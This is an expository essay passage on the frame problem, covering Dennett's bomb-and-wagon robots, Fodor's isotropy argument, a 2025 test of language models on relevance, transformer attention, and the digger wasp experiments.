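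The warning applies to anyone who offers a program as an explanation of human thought. It is not an objection to the program as a machine, since a robot can rescue its battery by a method no brain uses. Dennett also admits that the term "cognitive wheel" is vague, and that a model whose small details are cognitive wheels could still be accurate about people at a more general level.

### The reply that Dennett had renamed a technical problem

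Researchers in artificial intelligence objected to calling R2D1's trouble the frame problem, though hardly any denied that the robot was in trouble. Hayes called the wider problem "the whole pudding". According to his notes, McCarthy thought the frame problem was separate from the qualification problem and easier. McDermott subtitled a 1987 paper "Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem". In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, McCarthy (1985) proposed keeping the old name for the narrow problem and liked McDermott's name for the wider one, "the prediction problem".

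McCarthy agreed with almost everything else in the essay. He also agreed with McDermott that nonmonotonic reasoning had essentially solved the narrow problem, which was premature, since McDermott and Hanks published the Yale shooting problem a year later. He complained that the walking encyclopedia lacked a mechanism, because an encyclopedia that contained only knowledge wouldn't walk anywhere, let alone over a cliff. But he acknowledged that the kind of reasoning program he had long wanted did not yet exist and that the difficulties of building one were poorly understood, which concedes most of Dennett's point.

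Lormand, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agrees that the name itself matters little. He has two weightier objections.

The wider problem of deciding what is relevant is separate from the narrow frame problem, rather than a larger version of it. A computer whose only job was to report as many effects of an event as it could would have no relevance problem, because every effect would be relevant to its job. It would still need a way to infer what stays the same without a frame axiom for each fact. Lormand concludes that the relevance problem is no argument against the "sleeping dog" strategy that STRIPS used. He is right, because the strategy was never meant to find what is relevant. Dennett can reply that a robot with only this strategy would do what R1 did.

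Lormand's other objection is that the relevance problem is easy. Dennett's robots start from their plan and deduce whatever they can, but it is usually quicker to work backward from the goal as well. A robot that starts from its goal will see that the battery has to end up far from the bomb. It can then work out how pulling the wagon affects the positions of batteries and bombs, without ever considering the colour of the walls. It will find a rule that whatever is on a wagon moves with it, check what is on the wagon, find the bomb there, and reject the plan.

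This would have saved R1's battery. For less obvious cases, Lormand suggests that the robot rank its rules by how reliable they are, how likely they are to apply and how useful they have been. It would try the highest-ranked rules first and move down the ranking only if those didn't achieve its goal. People who study wagons or bombs would then have to work out how to rank the rules about them.

Suppose, however, that the bomb is on a shelf and that a squeaking wheel will set it off. From the best-ranked rules, the robot infers that pulling the wagon out takes the battery away from the bomb. The search has succeeded, so the robot stops before reaching the rule about squeaks. Lormand allows that a robot might check more conditions when a great deal is at stake, but here the bomb is already ticking. His method makes the search much shorter, but it gives the robot no way to determine when a short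 search is enough.

McDermott also had an answer to this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People often fail to foresee the consequences of their actions even when they have all the information they need, as beginners at chess do, so a robot should not have to meet a higher standard. That makes the engineer's task more manageable, but it does not explain how people miss so few of the things that matter when they search so little.

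### Dreyfus's answer

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised artificial intelligence since the 1960s, thought the designers went wrong when they gave the robot a stock of neutral facts and then asked it to find the important ones. If the robot uses the context to decide what is relevant, it first has to recognise the context. To do that, it has to pick out the relevant features of its surroundings, which depends on a broader context, and so on. Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts". For example, a program with an outline for birthday parties needs some way of recognising that it is at a birthday party.

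Dreyfus held that skilled people don't face this problem, a view he took from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* explains that people start out living among practices and connections that make the world familiar to them. They become observers with theories about a world of objects later, when common sense isn't enough. An experienced driver who sees a ball roll into the road brakes at once. On Dreyfus's view, the ball already looks like a reason to brake to someone with that skill, so the driver doesn't have to pick it out of a list of facts about the street.

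This seems to describe driving accurately, as Hume's account does the child and the cookies, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Dreyfus doesn't explain how familiarity with the world lets people work out what is relevant in an unusual case. Dreyfus did point to a possible mechanism in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, in which past experience leaves the brain with stable patterns of activity that sort the possible responses to a situation. Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed a different mechanism, in which many specialised processes in the brain each search for what is relevant to their own tasks, and a shared workspace combines the results.

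Dennett thought that many of Dreyfus's complaints were really about the frame problem, although Dreyfus didn't mention it in his 1972 book. Unlike Dreyfus, Dennett thought it was "everyone's problem" and not a special failing of computers, because if people are physical systems, something in them also selects what is relevant. In *Framing the Predictive Mind*, Reynolds (2024) applies Dreyfus's criticism to a newer theory, predictive processing, which holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. Reynolds finds that some of the difficulties seem worse for this theory.

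### Oka's test of 13 language models

Language models made it possible to ask a machine in ordinary words which facts are relevant. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, did this with a new story instead of the robots and the bomb. The model is a guide in a city, and the prompt lists ten things happening there, including children playing in a square, a broken-down car, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, late trains, and mimosa flowering in a park. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, and then suggest a route. The prompt adds that the path near the café is closed, and that after the library the visitor wants to take a train to a museum.

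Oka ran the prompt five times on each of 13 models, counting two versions of one model separately. ChatGPT 4o, which was one of the 13, then graded the answers with the models' names removed. It used six criteria worth ten points each, including picking out relevant information, adapting to the new facts and explaining the choice clearly.

| Model | Average score out of 60 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 |
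| ChatGPT 4o | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 |
| Phi-3 mini, compressed to 8 bits | 19.0 |
| TinyLlama v0.2 and v1.0 | 10.0 each |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.8 |
| Phi-1 | 0.0 |

The four large commercial models did far better than the nine small open ones, several of which often gave no usable answer. Oka concludes that some commercial models are beginning to have a real ability to answer the problem. Much stronger models have come out since.

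The gap is too large to be an accident of grading, but the exact scores deserve little weight. Oka had no human grades to compare with ChatGPT 4o's. Oka describes the answers from the two versions of Phi-3 as having the same content on the surface, yet one scored 28 and the other 19. The prompt also has no map, so nobody can check whether a route is good or whether the unsafe building is near it.

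The test's best feature is that the importance of a fact changes with the visitor's goal. The late trains don't matter while the visitor is walking to the library, but they do once the visitor wants to take a train to the museum. A model that first dismisses the delays and then brings them up has adjusted to the new goal. R2D1's designers wanted their robot to judge relevance to its task in this way.

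The task is nevertheless much easier than R2D1's, because somebody has already reduced everything that is true of the city to ten sentences. The model then has to sort them into those that matter and those that don't. This procedure was fatal to R2D1, but it is quick with only ten items. The prompt also makes clear that the question is about relevance, whereas nobody told R1 to think about what else was on the wagon.

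Using a new story was sensible, because Dennett's has been in print for four decades and is easy to find online. A model that warns about the bomb on the wagon may only be repeating the story's moral. But advice about getting around a city is also very common in training text. Oka's scores fit two explanations, since a good answer about the library could come from a general ability to judge what is relevant or from many similar examples in which people mentioned roadworks and late trains and left out the flowers.

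A model that perfectly describes what is relevant might still not act on it. The agents that Mouseli and Moayedi studied could base their answers about a lock on one part of a text and their actions on another. In Oka's test, the model only has to answer, and there is no penalty for taking too long. In a test closer to Dennett's story, an agent would control the wagon under a time limit, with the bomb's position given among thousands of other facts and no mention of relevance. The tester would run it once with the bomb on the wagon and once with the bomb on a shelf, to see whether the agent behaves differently or, like R1, pulls the wagon out both times.

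## Fodor's argument that any belief may bear on any other

Dennett described what goes wrong when a robot has to pick out the relevant part of its knowledge, but did not explain why engineers could not simply write rules for doing it. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor offered an explanation. Fodor had played a leading part in establishing the theory that thinking is a kind of computation, but he came to believe that the theory fails for the most intelligent kinds of thinking. He argued this in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), in a 1987 essay about frames and "fridgeons", and in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000).

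The 1983 book contrasts thinking with perception. In a well-known illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, takes this as a sign that vision works from its own limited store of information and can't use everything else the person believes. He calls such a system a module. A module has little trouble with relevance because it uses so little information. Thinking isn't limited in this way, so a chess player's next move can depend on the position, what the opponent seems to be planning, and whether the player wants to win or is only fooling around.

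Fodor used two terms for what makes thinking different, both taken from the way scientists support their theories. A body of belief is isotropic if any belief in it may turn out to bear on any other. For example, Fodor said that botany constrains astronomy if somebody can think of a way to connect them. Tree rings are one such connection. In 2012 the physicist Fusa Miyake and colleagues found a sudden jump in radioactive carbon, dating from about 775, in the rings of old Japanese cedars. Most researchers now attribute the jump to a huge burst of particles from the Sun, although scientists in 1900 would not have counted cedar trees as possible evidence about the Sun.

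A body of belief is Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, if the support for each belief depends on properties of the whole, such as its simplicity and plausibility. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Because the theory explained so much else, some of them kept it and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Observers found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, astronomers proposed another planet and named it Vulcan, but there was no such planet, and Einstein replaced Newton's theory instead. The two anomalies looked much alike, and astronomers could not have determined from either observation alone whether to add a planet or change the theory.

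Fodor thought that everyday thinking works the same way on a smaller scale. The comparison is convincing for isotropy, because Chow's example of the football match and the beer in the fridge has the same pattern as the cedars and the Sun. It is less convincing for the Quinean property, because scientists can spend decades comparing whole theories, but someone deciding whether to buy beer does not. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, suggest that Fodor credits individuals with a rationality that only begins to appear in long-lasting collective enterprises such as science.

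### Computation over local features

In the 2000 book, Fodor turned these observations into an argument against the classical computational theory of mind. According to this theory, thoughts are like sentences in an inner language, and thinking depends only on their syntax, meaning which symbols they contain and how the symbols fit together. Fodor's example is the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow. This thought badly complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but makes no difference to a plan to drive there, even though its syntax is the same in both cases.

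Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, reconstruct the argument in ten steps. A shorter version is:

1. If the classical theory is true, thinking responds only to the syntax of mental representations.
2. Syntax is a local feature. A representation keeps the same syntax whatever other beliefs surround it.
3. A local feature could only add the same fixed amount of complication to every plan.
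4. How much a belief complicates a plan varies from one plan to another.
5. So no local feature of a belief determines how much it complicates a plan.
6. Thinking does respond to how much a belief complicates a plan.
7. Therefore the classical theory does not account for all thinking.

One can put "relevance" in place of "complication" and get an argument that no computation over local features can judge what is relevant.

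Ludwig and Schneider call Fodor's argument self-defeating because they think his own definitions and assumptions show that one of its premises is false. A simple sum shows why premise 3 is doubtful. The numeral 3 is the same wherever it appears, but adding it to 4 and 6 turns an even total into an odd one, while adding it to 5 and 6 turns an odd total into an even one. A pocket calculator responds only to numerals, yet it gets both totals right because it processes the 3 together with the other numbers. In the same way, a program could process the sentence about the wind together with each plan and find that only the sailing plan has a step that needs wind.

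Fodor had considered letting a computation range over whole sets of beliefs, but he thought there were far too many beliefs for this to be feasible. He is right if the search is exhaustive. A thinker with a million beliefs has about 500 billion pairs and about 170 quadrillion groups of three. Groups matter because the football result bears on the beer only in combination with a belief about which team the friend supports and another about how the friend celebrates. This conclusion differs from step 7 because it concerns how long a computation would take, so it depends on whether some method can find the right groups without trying them all.

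### Leaving beliefs alone unless something disturbs them

The "sleeping dog" strategy, which STRIPS used, is one way to avoid trying them all. Lormand (1991) describes a way of storing facts that implements it. A record that a bomb was on a wagon at time 1 does not cover time 2. If the record says "the bomb is on the wagon from time 1 onward", the program does not have to update it as time passes. If the program learns that somebody took the bomb off at time 100, it replaces "onward" with "to time 99" and changes nothing else in its memory.

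The strategy needs some indication of which records to reconsider. The philosopher John Haugeland objected that these indications depend on the surroundings in endless ways. For example, pulling the wagon normally brings the bomb along, but not if someone has tied the bomb to the doorknob. Lormand replied that every system that draws conclusions about the real world has this difficulty, whether or not it uses the strategy. So the strategy doesn't cause the difficulty, though it doesn't remove it either.

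In the 1987 essay, Fodor also objected to the strategy of having a program attend only to what has changed. He called a particle a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Turning on the fridge therefore makes every particle in the universe a fridgeon, and turning it off makes them all stop being fridgeons. The program would have to attend to more facts than it could store. Anyone can define as many such properties as they like, so Fodor concluded that the strategy is useless without a rule for keeping the "kooky" ones out. Hayes retorted that Fodor had no idea what the frame problem was.

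As a point about logic, the objection is easy to answer, because one sentence covers every particle: something is a fridgeon exactly when it is a particle and the fridge is on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead takes the objection to concern the justification for the law of inertia. The law seems reasonable because most things stay the same when somebody acts, but that depends on which properties we count, and logic gives no reason to count colours and positions rather than fridgeons.

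The encyclopedia compares this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who made up the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain date and blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the emeralds alone give no reason to expect green ones afterwards. Lormand points out that "grue" leads to bad predictions, whereas "fridgeon" leads to good ones. If a single particle is a fridgeon, the fridge must be on, so all the others are fridgeons too. The only problem with fridgeons is the effort of keeping track of them.

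Lormand also proposes a way to avoid that problem. People can understand Fodor's argument without updating any beliefs about particles when he flicks the fridge's switch, so they must keep the definition of "fridgeon" in something like a mental dictionary, separate from their store of facts. To check whether a neutron called Nancy is a fridgeon, a system looks up the definition, confirms that Nancy is a particle and that the fridge is on, draws the conclusion in temporary working memory, and then erases it. If somebody tells the system that Nancy is a fridgeon, it stores those two facts instead. The permanent store holds only basic concepts and a few defined ones that the system uses so often that it needs them ready.

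This works well for fridgeons and is useful for ordinary things too. If the robot in the kitchen records the spoon's position as a place on the shelf, the record becomes false when the robot moves the cup. If it records that the spoon is in the cup, and works out the spoon's position only when needed, it can move the cup without changing the record. But if the robot turns the cup upside down, it is the second record that becomes false. Which facts the robot can safely leave alone depends on how it describes them and on what is likely to happen in that kitchen.

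Lormand's rule also needs a supply of basic concepts. A system that began with the basic concepts "particle" and "fridgeon" could define "Fodor's fridge is on" as "some particle is a fridgeon", and the rule would then keep the wrong fact in the dictionary. Lormand accepts that a well-informed system has to learn what follows from what, but replies, as he does to Haugeland, that every system has this problem. But programmers chose the terms in the programs of that period, and the strategy succeeded in large part because they knew which properties tend to last.

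Gryz doubts that the odd properties matter much. The position of an elementary particle is a natural property that changes even more often than Fodor's fridge goes on and off, but people leave it out of their reasoning because it is irrelevant to almost anything they do. If Gryz is right, choosing the right terms is part of the relevance problem rather than a deeper problem.

### Whether fallible shortcuts are enough

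Sperber and Wilson think that Fodor set a standard that nobody meets. They imagine someone choosing a dinner for Granny. She likes Italian food, raves about a restaurant known for its osso bucco, a veal dish, and has complained of always getting kedgeree, so the host decides on osso bucco. Granny may once have said that good veal is impossible to find, and the host knows this but never thinks of it. People use some of the relevant evidence they have, but never all of it. If rationality required all of it, the host would presumably also have to search libraries and other people's memories before cooking.

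Instead of Fodor's standard, they propose that information is more relevant to someone the more it changes their beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. A plain statement that a lottery ticket has won $500 is therefore more relevant than a logical riddle from which the same fact follows. This also explains why people don't think about fridgeons. Nothing further follows from concluding that a particle is a fridgeon, whereas food being in a fridge implies that it will keep longer and taste different, which has further implications.

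Fodor called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Sperber and Wilson answer that a person usually has several trains of thought competing for attention. The mind can put more effort into one while it produces results and drop it when it stops. It need not calculate how relevant anything is, as long as it can tell whether things are getting better or worse. They admit that such a mind will pursue many useless thoughts for too long and abandon some promising ones too early. They add that an individual's chances of making a true scientific discovery are extremely slim.

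This account plausibly explains how people stop searching their beliefs, but it explains less about how they start with relevant ones. The method begins with whatever comes to mind most easily, so it depends on a memory in which easy thoughts are often relevant. Sperber and Wilson attribute this to evolution and learning, but they don't claim to have a theory of how memory comes to be organised that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor replied to appeals to human fallibility that they provide no way to decide what to consider and what to leave out. A robot that ignored a random 99% of its beliefs would also be fallible, but it would accomplish little.

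Fast search does not settle the matter by itself either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a web search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" among billions in a fraction of a second. A system can therefore be quick without keeping its information in small separate stores. But somebody has to type in the words, because the engine has no way of telling that bananas and mandolins are relevant.

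### The global workspace

Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) reports that Shanahan and Baars presented a convenient solution to the frame problem as one of the virtues of Baars's global workspace theory. In this theory, the brain's specialised processes compete for access to a shared workspace. The winning message is broadcast to all the processes, and each responds if the message is relevant to its function. Fodor seems to picture a single central process that has to go through the candidates one after another, whereas in this theory the specialised processes all check for relevance at the same time.

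Chow's example shows what this could achieve. The system broadcasts the question of whether there is beer in the friend's fridge to all the processes. A process that handles information about the friend returns the belief that he drinks too much when his team wins. If this belief wins the competition, the system broadcasts it too, and a process that tracks football returns the belief that the team won tonight. In two rounds the system has assembled a group of three beliefs without trying any of the quadrillions of other groups.

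The weak point of the proposal is the competition between processes. In the first round, another process could have responded with the fact that the friend's fridge is white, or that it came from a shop that has since closed. Both facts are about the fridge, but they don't help. The workspace needs some way of giving the useful response a better chance, and running the processes in parallel doesn't provide one. So Shanahan and Baars have a good answer to the objection that searching through everything must take too long, but their architecture leaves open how each process learns when to respond and how strongly, which is most of what Fodor wanted to know.

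### What attention in a transformer can reach

The transformer, the type of network behind most language models, also compares many things at once, and it learns how much weight to give them. It divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how a mechanism called attention then revises every vector using information from the others, weighted by how relevant they are in context. From each token's vector the network computes three more: a query q, a key k and a value v. When it revises token i, the weight it gives to token j is

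w(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all the tokens that token i may draw on. The weights add up to 1, and the network mixes the value vectors in those proportions. In a model that predicts text, each token may draw on itself and on earlier tokens. The network repeats all this in many layers, with several sets of weights in each.

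Fodor's premise about local features does not hold for these vectors. If a passage describes a plan to sail to Chicago and then says that there will be no wind tomorrow, the vector for "wind" soon differs from what it would have been after a plan to drive. Any token in the passage can affect any later one, without anyone deciding beforehand which pairs might matter. Within its input, a transformer is therefore isotropic in principle, even though it is an ordinary computation. It also needs a lot of computation, roughly as Fodor predicted. A passage of 1,000 tokens has about half a million pairs to weigh, and one of 100,000 tokens has about five billion, for each set of weights in each layer. Computers can manage this because they process the pairs in parallel and because the network weighs only pairs, not every possible group. Larger groups can still have an effect, since later layers work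 on vectors that already combine several tokens.

A model can have access to everything in its input and still misjudge it. Training sets the parameters that produce the queries and keys, and the resulting attention scores may give a decisive sentence hardly any weight.

Ludwig and Schneider raise another difficulty when they explain why Fodor insisted on local syntax. A theory of thinking needs an account of what makes a belief the same in two different settings, which is hard to give if the representation changes with its surroundings. Researchers who look for beliefs in language models have run into a practical version of this problem. Millière and Buckner cite 2024 work by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who tested probes trained to tell true statements from false ones by a model's internal activity. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements, presumably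 because they had picked up something that went along with truth in the original sentences.

Most of what a language model has learned is in its weights, and attention does not range over those as it does over the text the model is processing. The weights are the numbers the network uses to make comparisons, not a list of facts that it could compare with the passage one by one. A fact stored in them affects the answer only if the text produces activity that activates it. If a prompt mentions tonight's result, the friend's team and the friend's habits, attention can connect all three to the question about beer. If the model learned about the team and the habits in training and the prompt mentions neither, something about the prompt has to activate that knowledge. No step in the computation checks whether the weights hold another fact that would have changed the answer.

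Stored knowledge can also affect judgments it has no bearing on. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that language models can develop a general mechanism for judging whether an argument of the form "all A are B, all B are C" is valid, whatever A, B and C may be. When a valid argument has a false conclusion, knowledge stored elsewhere in the network can override this mechanism. People make the same mistake, and in both cases the irrelevant belief gets used because it is easily available.

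Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This helps them combine knowledge stored in their weights with knowledge in their input, because a fact that a model writes down becomes part of the input, where attention can connect it with everything else there, much as a message in the global workspace becomes available to all the processes. But the model still has to write down the right fact. Fodor asked how a thinker finds the relevant belief, and for knowledge stored in the weights, the answer depends on what training has achieved, which has to be tested by experiment.

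### Dietrich and Fields on the halting problem

Some philosophers have looked for a proof that no machine could solve the frame problem completely. Dietrich and Fields (2020), in *Equivalence of the Frame and Halting Problems*, argue that in an open environment it is exactly as hard as the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

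Dietrich and Fields consider a finite agent in an environment larger than itself. The agent can use only part of its memory to represent the environment, so it can never observe all of the environment at once. They generously assume that the agent knows its own program. To know what to update after an action, it has to predict what it will observe next, which depends on both the hidden and the visible parts of the environment. They then offer an argument in each direction.

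Computer scientists normally compare the difficulty of two problems by reduction. To show that problem B is at least as hard as problem A, they give a mechanical method for turning every case of A into a case of B with the same answer, so that any solution to B would also solve A. To show that the two problems are equally hard, they need a reduction in each direction.

Dietrich and Fields begin by supposing that the agent can't solve the frame problem. It then doesn't know the full state of the world or the rule by which the world changes, so they conclude that it can't build or recognise a device that would determine whether this rule, starting from this state, ever halts. They infer this from the agent's ignorance rather than by reducing one problem to the other. In the halting problem, the solver is given the whole program and the whole input. Someone who can't see two numbers can't add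 them, but that doesn't make addition unsolvable.

In the other direction, they start from Turing's result that no program can decide halting in general. They say the agent therefore can't deduce that its next state is not a halting state, even if it knows everything about its present one. This doesn't follow, because anyone who has a program and its complete current state can find the next state by running the program for one step. Turing's result rules out a single method for determining whether any given program will ever stop, not for determining what it will do next.

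The halting problem does reduce to a modified version of the frame problem. Take any program and input, and imagine a room with a lamp and a computer with unlimited memory. Pressing a button makes the computer run the program on that input, and the lamp lights if the program stops. A robot that could always determine whether pressing the button will ever change the lamp could solve the halting problem, so no robot can. But this version concerns the whole future and requires a computer that nobody can build. A robot that only has to know what will be different a second from now does not face this obstacle. The reduction also goes in only one direction, so it would not show that the two problems are equally hard.

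Dietrich and Fields also argue from Rice's theorem, according to which no program can decide in general whether other programs compute a given function. They define the frame problem here as deciding whether a given program always makes the right updates. Even if such programs exist, the theorem rules out only a general method for identifying them, which is a different problem from making the updates. It also rules out a general method for identifying programs that add correctly, but pocket calculators can still add.

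Their paper does support a weaker claim, that a finite agent in an open environment has no guarantee of updating its beliefs correctly. This claim doesn't depend on Turing's or Rice's results. Suppose that two rooms look the same to a robot, but in one of them a hidden thread connects the wagon to a vase. The robot has the same information in both rooms, so it has no basis for predicting different effects when it pulls the wagon, and whatever it predicts about the vase will be wrong in one of them. Dietrich and Fields apply the point to people as well, citing antibiotic resistance and climate change as side effects that nobody adequately anticipated. They conclude that every solution is a rule of thumb that may fail unpredictably. This doesn't establish how often such a rule fails, and most people would accept a robot that failed to make tea once in a million attempts.

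The hidden thread also poses a different problem from Fodor's. He asked how a thinker finds what matters among the things it already believes. Dennett's first robot, for example, lost its battery even though it had the bomb's position in memory. If a robot breaks the vase because of a thread it could not have detected, the accident doesn't show how well the robot judges relevance. To test that, a tester has to let the robot see the thread first.

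## The digger wasp, whose behaviour looks informed until someone interferes

Biologists tested animals in roughly this way long before anyone built a robot. In the best-known case, the experimenter made a change that the animal could plainly see.

When a female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* is ready to lay, she digs a burrow, finds a cricket and paralyses it with a sting. She drags the cricket to the burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she briefly goes inside. Then she comes out, drags the cricket in, lays an egg on it and closes the burrow. The larva that hatches eats the cricket, which has stayed fresh because it is still alive. This looks like foresight, as if the wasp knew that her young would need food and that something might have got into the burrow while she was hunting.

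In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported moving a wasp's cricket a few inches from the entrance to its burrow while the wasp was inside. The wasp came out, fetched the cricket back to the entrance and went inside again without it. Fabre moved the cricket again, and the wasp did the same thing. He tried this forty times with one wasp, and it never dragged the cricket straight in.

Moving the cricket changes nothing inside the burrow. If the wasp goes in to check that the burrow is clear, it has just found that out. A program with the law of inertia would retain that fact after the cricket was moved, but the wasp behaves as if it had never looked.

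### How the wasp became an example of mindlessness

Philosophers mostly learned of the experiment from the engineer Dean Wooldridge. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote's history. In *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963), Wooldridge presents the repetition as simply what *Sphex* does and doesn't mention Fabre. He compares the behaviour to subroutines in a computer's memory that certain inputs trigger. He also wanted to explain human intelligence mechanically, and the wasp was a convenient place to start.

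The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge's passage in *Scientific American* in 1982. In the version reproduced on a web page called *Sphex*, he introduces it by asking which kinds of objects have concepts stored inside them. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. Dennett had already used the wasp in 1973 as an example of behaviour that can be explained mechanically, without reference to beliefs or goals. In *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will, he discussed the fear that people are sphexish too, only less obviously. Wooldridge's passage also appears in a reprint of "Cognitive Wheels".

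They inferred, roughly, that the wasp doesn't understand why it checks the burrow. The routine works in the usual case, when nobody moves the cricket. But when someone does, the wasp keeps checking a burrow it has just checked, which an animal that understood the purpose of the check would not do. Since Fabre changed only the cricket's position, not the wasp, they reasoned that it didn't understand in the usual case either. The philosopher Peter Carruthers concluded in 2004 that the wasp "appears to have no conception of the overall goal of the sequence".

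The last step of the argument is good, but the earlier claim about how wasps behave has problems, as does the assumption about what the check is for.

### What Fabre and later observers found

Fabre's own results were mixed. The other wasps he tested in the first colony were as persistent as the one he tried forty times, and so was the next generation a year later. But at a second colony of the same species, some distance away, the wasps went back inside two or three times, then seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it in. The next day, in a different place, he again found wasps that kept going back inside. Fabre later called the adaptable wasps a minority, though he had observed two persistent colonies and one adaptable one. Keijzer points out that he gave no reason for this claim, though it suited his belief that God had given each species its instincts.

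Around 1900 the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the experiment on a wasp of a different species, which hunts grasshoppers. The wasp went back inside four times before dragging the grasshopper in. It did much the same the next day, and on the last day of the experiment it went inside seven times first. The wasp could evidently skip the visit, but it took at least as many trials on the later days, so it doesn't seem to have learned anything that lasted overnight.

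Wooldridge probably read about the Peckhams' wasp. His chapter's references include *The Science of Life*, a huge popular work by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which describes Fabre's forty repetitions in words very similar to Wooldridge's. The same paragraph reports that the Peckhams' wasp was "not quite so automatic", but Wooldridge left that out. He also didn't name Fabre, so his readers, who generally knew little about insects, had no easy way to find the Peckhams' finding.

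Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner, the Ribis and Jane Brockmann all repeated the test later in the twentieth century, some of them with caterpillar-hunting wasps of the related genus *Ammophila*. Keijzer collects their results:

| Study | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | up to 20 repetitions before the wasp dragged the prey in |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | also up to 20 |
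| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | no more than three or four |
| Teschner, 1959 | one wasp of a third species | 15 |
| Ribi and Ribi, 1979 | *Sphex cognatus* | "several" |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 wasps of the species the Peckhams used | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times; 10 dragged the prey in sooner |

Brockmann's test was the most systematic. It placed each wasp's prey at 15 positions in random order, spread in four directions and 2 to 8 centimetres from the entrance. Besides the 22 wasps in the table, five gave up looking for their prey and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann then retested 14 wasps, of which four stayed in the loop and five broke out of it.

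These studies refute the claim that *Sphex* always repeats itself without end, and Keijzer is right that endless repetition isn't standard. But long repetition is common, and the studies don't show that the wasps are generally quick to adapt. Among Brockmann's wasps that either kept repeating until the test ended or broke out of the loop, slightly more than half kept repeating, and nobody knows how much longer they would have continued.

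People still tell the simple version. NC State University's *Case Study*, a teaching page on sand wasps, calls the behaviour "highly rigid" and presents Fabre's experiment as a clear example of innate behaviour. Philosophy Now's *Wasps on Autopilot* relies on Wooldridge and Hofstadter. In 2007 two philosophers acknowledged in a footnote that the example might be wrong, but used it anyway because they thought the general idea was clear enough without it. Dennett eventually conceded in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* that the usual account was oversimplified.

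Keijzer suggests two reasons the anecdote has lasted. Fabre could use it to show that insects lack the kind of mind people have, and Wooldridge could use it to suggest that people are mechanisms too, so neither side had much reason to check it. The story may also appeal to a basic habit of sorting things into agents and objects. In a 2003 experiment by Justin Barrett and Amanda Johnson, moving shapes that usually looked alive stopped looking alive to people who could start the display themselves. A wasp that an experimenter can restart may lose its appearance of agency in the same way. Keijzer offers this second reason as a hypothesis, and nobody seems to have tested it on the wasp story.

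### What the repetition leaves open

Wooldridge assumed that the wasp goes inside to check that all is well. Fabre had guessed the same, suggesting that the wasp might be looking for an intruder, but he despaired of ever knowing for certain.

Teschner noticed that some *Ammophila sabulosa* wasps also use the visit to turn round. They enter the burrow head first, turn inside and come out facing their prey, ready to drag it in. Such a wasp can't skip the visit without finding another way to turn round, even if it remembers that the burrow was empty. Earlier reports, including Fabre's, don't make clear whether their wasps were turning round inside the burrow. The need to turn round can't fully explain the repeated visits, because *Ammophila adriaansei* turns round above ground and still repeated the visit up to 20 times.

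Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly useful in natural conditions, because prey easily gets stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Parasites may be another reason, since they are common around the burrows. A burrow may not stay clear for long, so a wasp that looks again after every interruption may lose less than one that relies on its last inspection.

Suppose a wasp really does go in to inspect the burrow, and repeats the visit forty times. It may keep no record of what it found. It may have a record but disregard it once something has disturbed the cricket. Or it may not recognise the cricket as the one it already brought, and so start again. These are different gaps in what the wasp knows, but moving the cricket produces the same behaviour in each case.

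At the end of the test, Brockmann put the prey exactly where the wasp had left it, and the wasp always drew it in. So even after 15 repetitions, these wasps could still go on to the next step. Finding the prey out of place seems to have kept them from doing so earlier. An experimenter could put a different cricket in the original spot to see whether the wasp responds to the position or to the particular cricket.

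A wasp that breaks out of the loop is no easier to interpret. It may have registered that the burrow is safe, or its tendency to repeat its movements may simply have worn off. Teschner watched one wasp, number 91, whose caterpillar kept sliding down a sandy slope. After failing six times to grab it quickly enough, the wasp dragged it to a point above the entrance, held it in place with its legs while turning round, and pulled it in. It would be hasty to base a theory of insect insight on this single observation, however ingenious the behaviour looks, and equally hasty to base a theory of insect stupidity on Fabre's forty trials. Someone who holds the projection thesis would expect people to make both mistakes.

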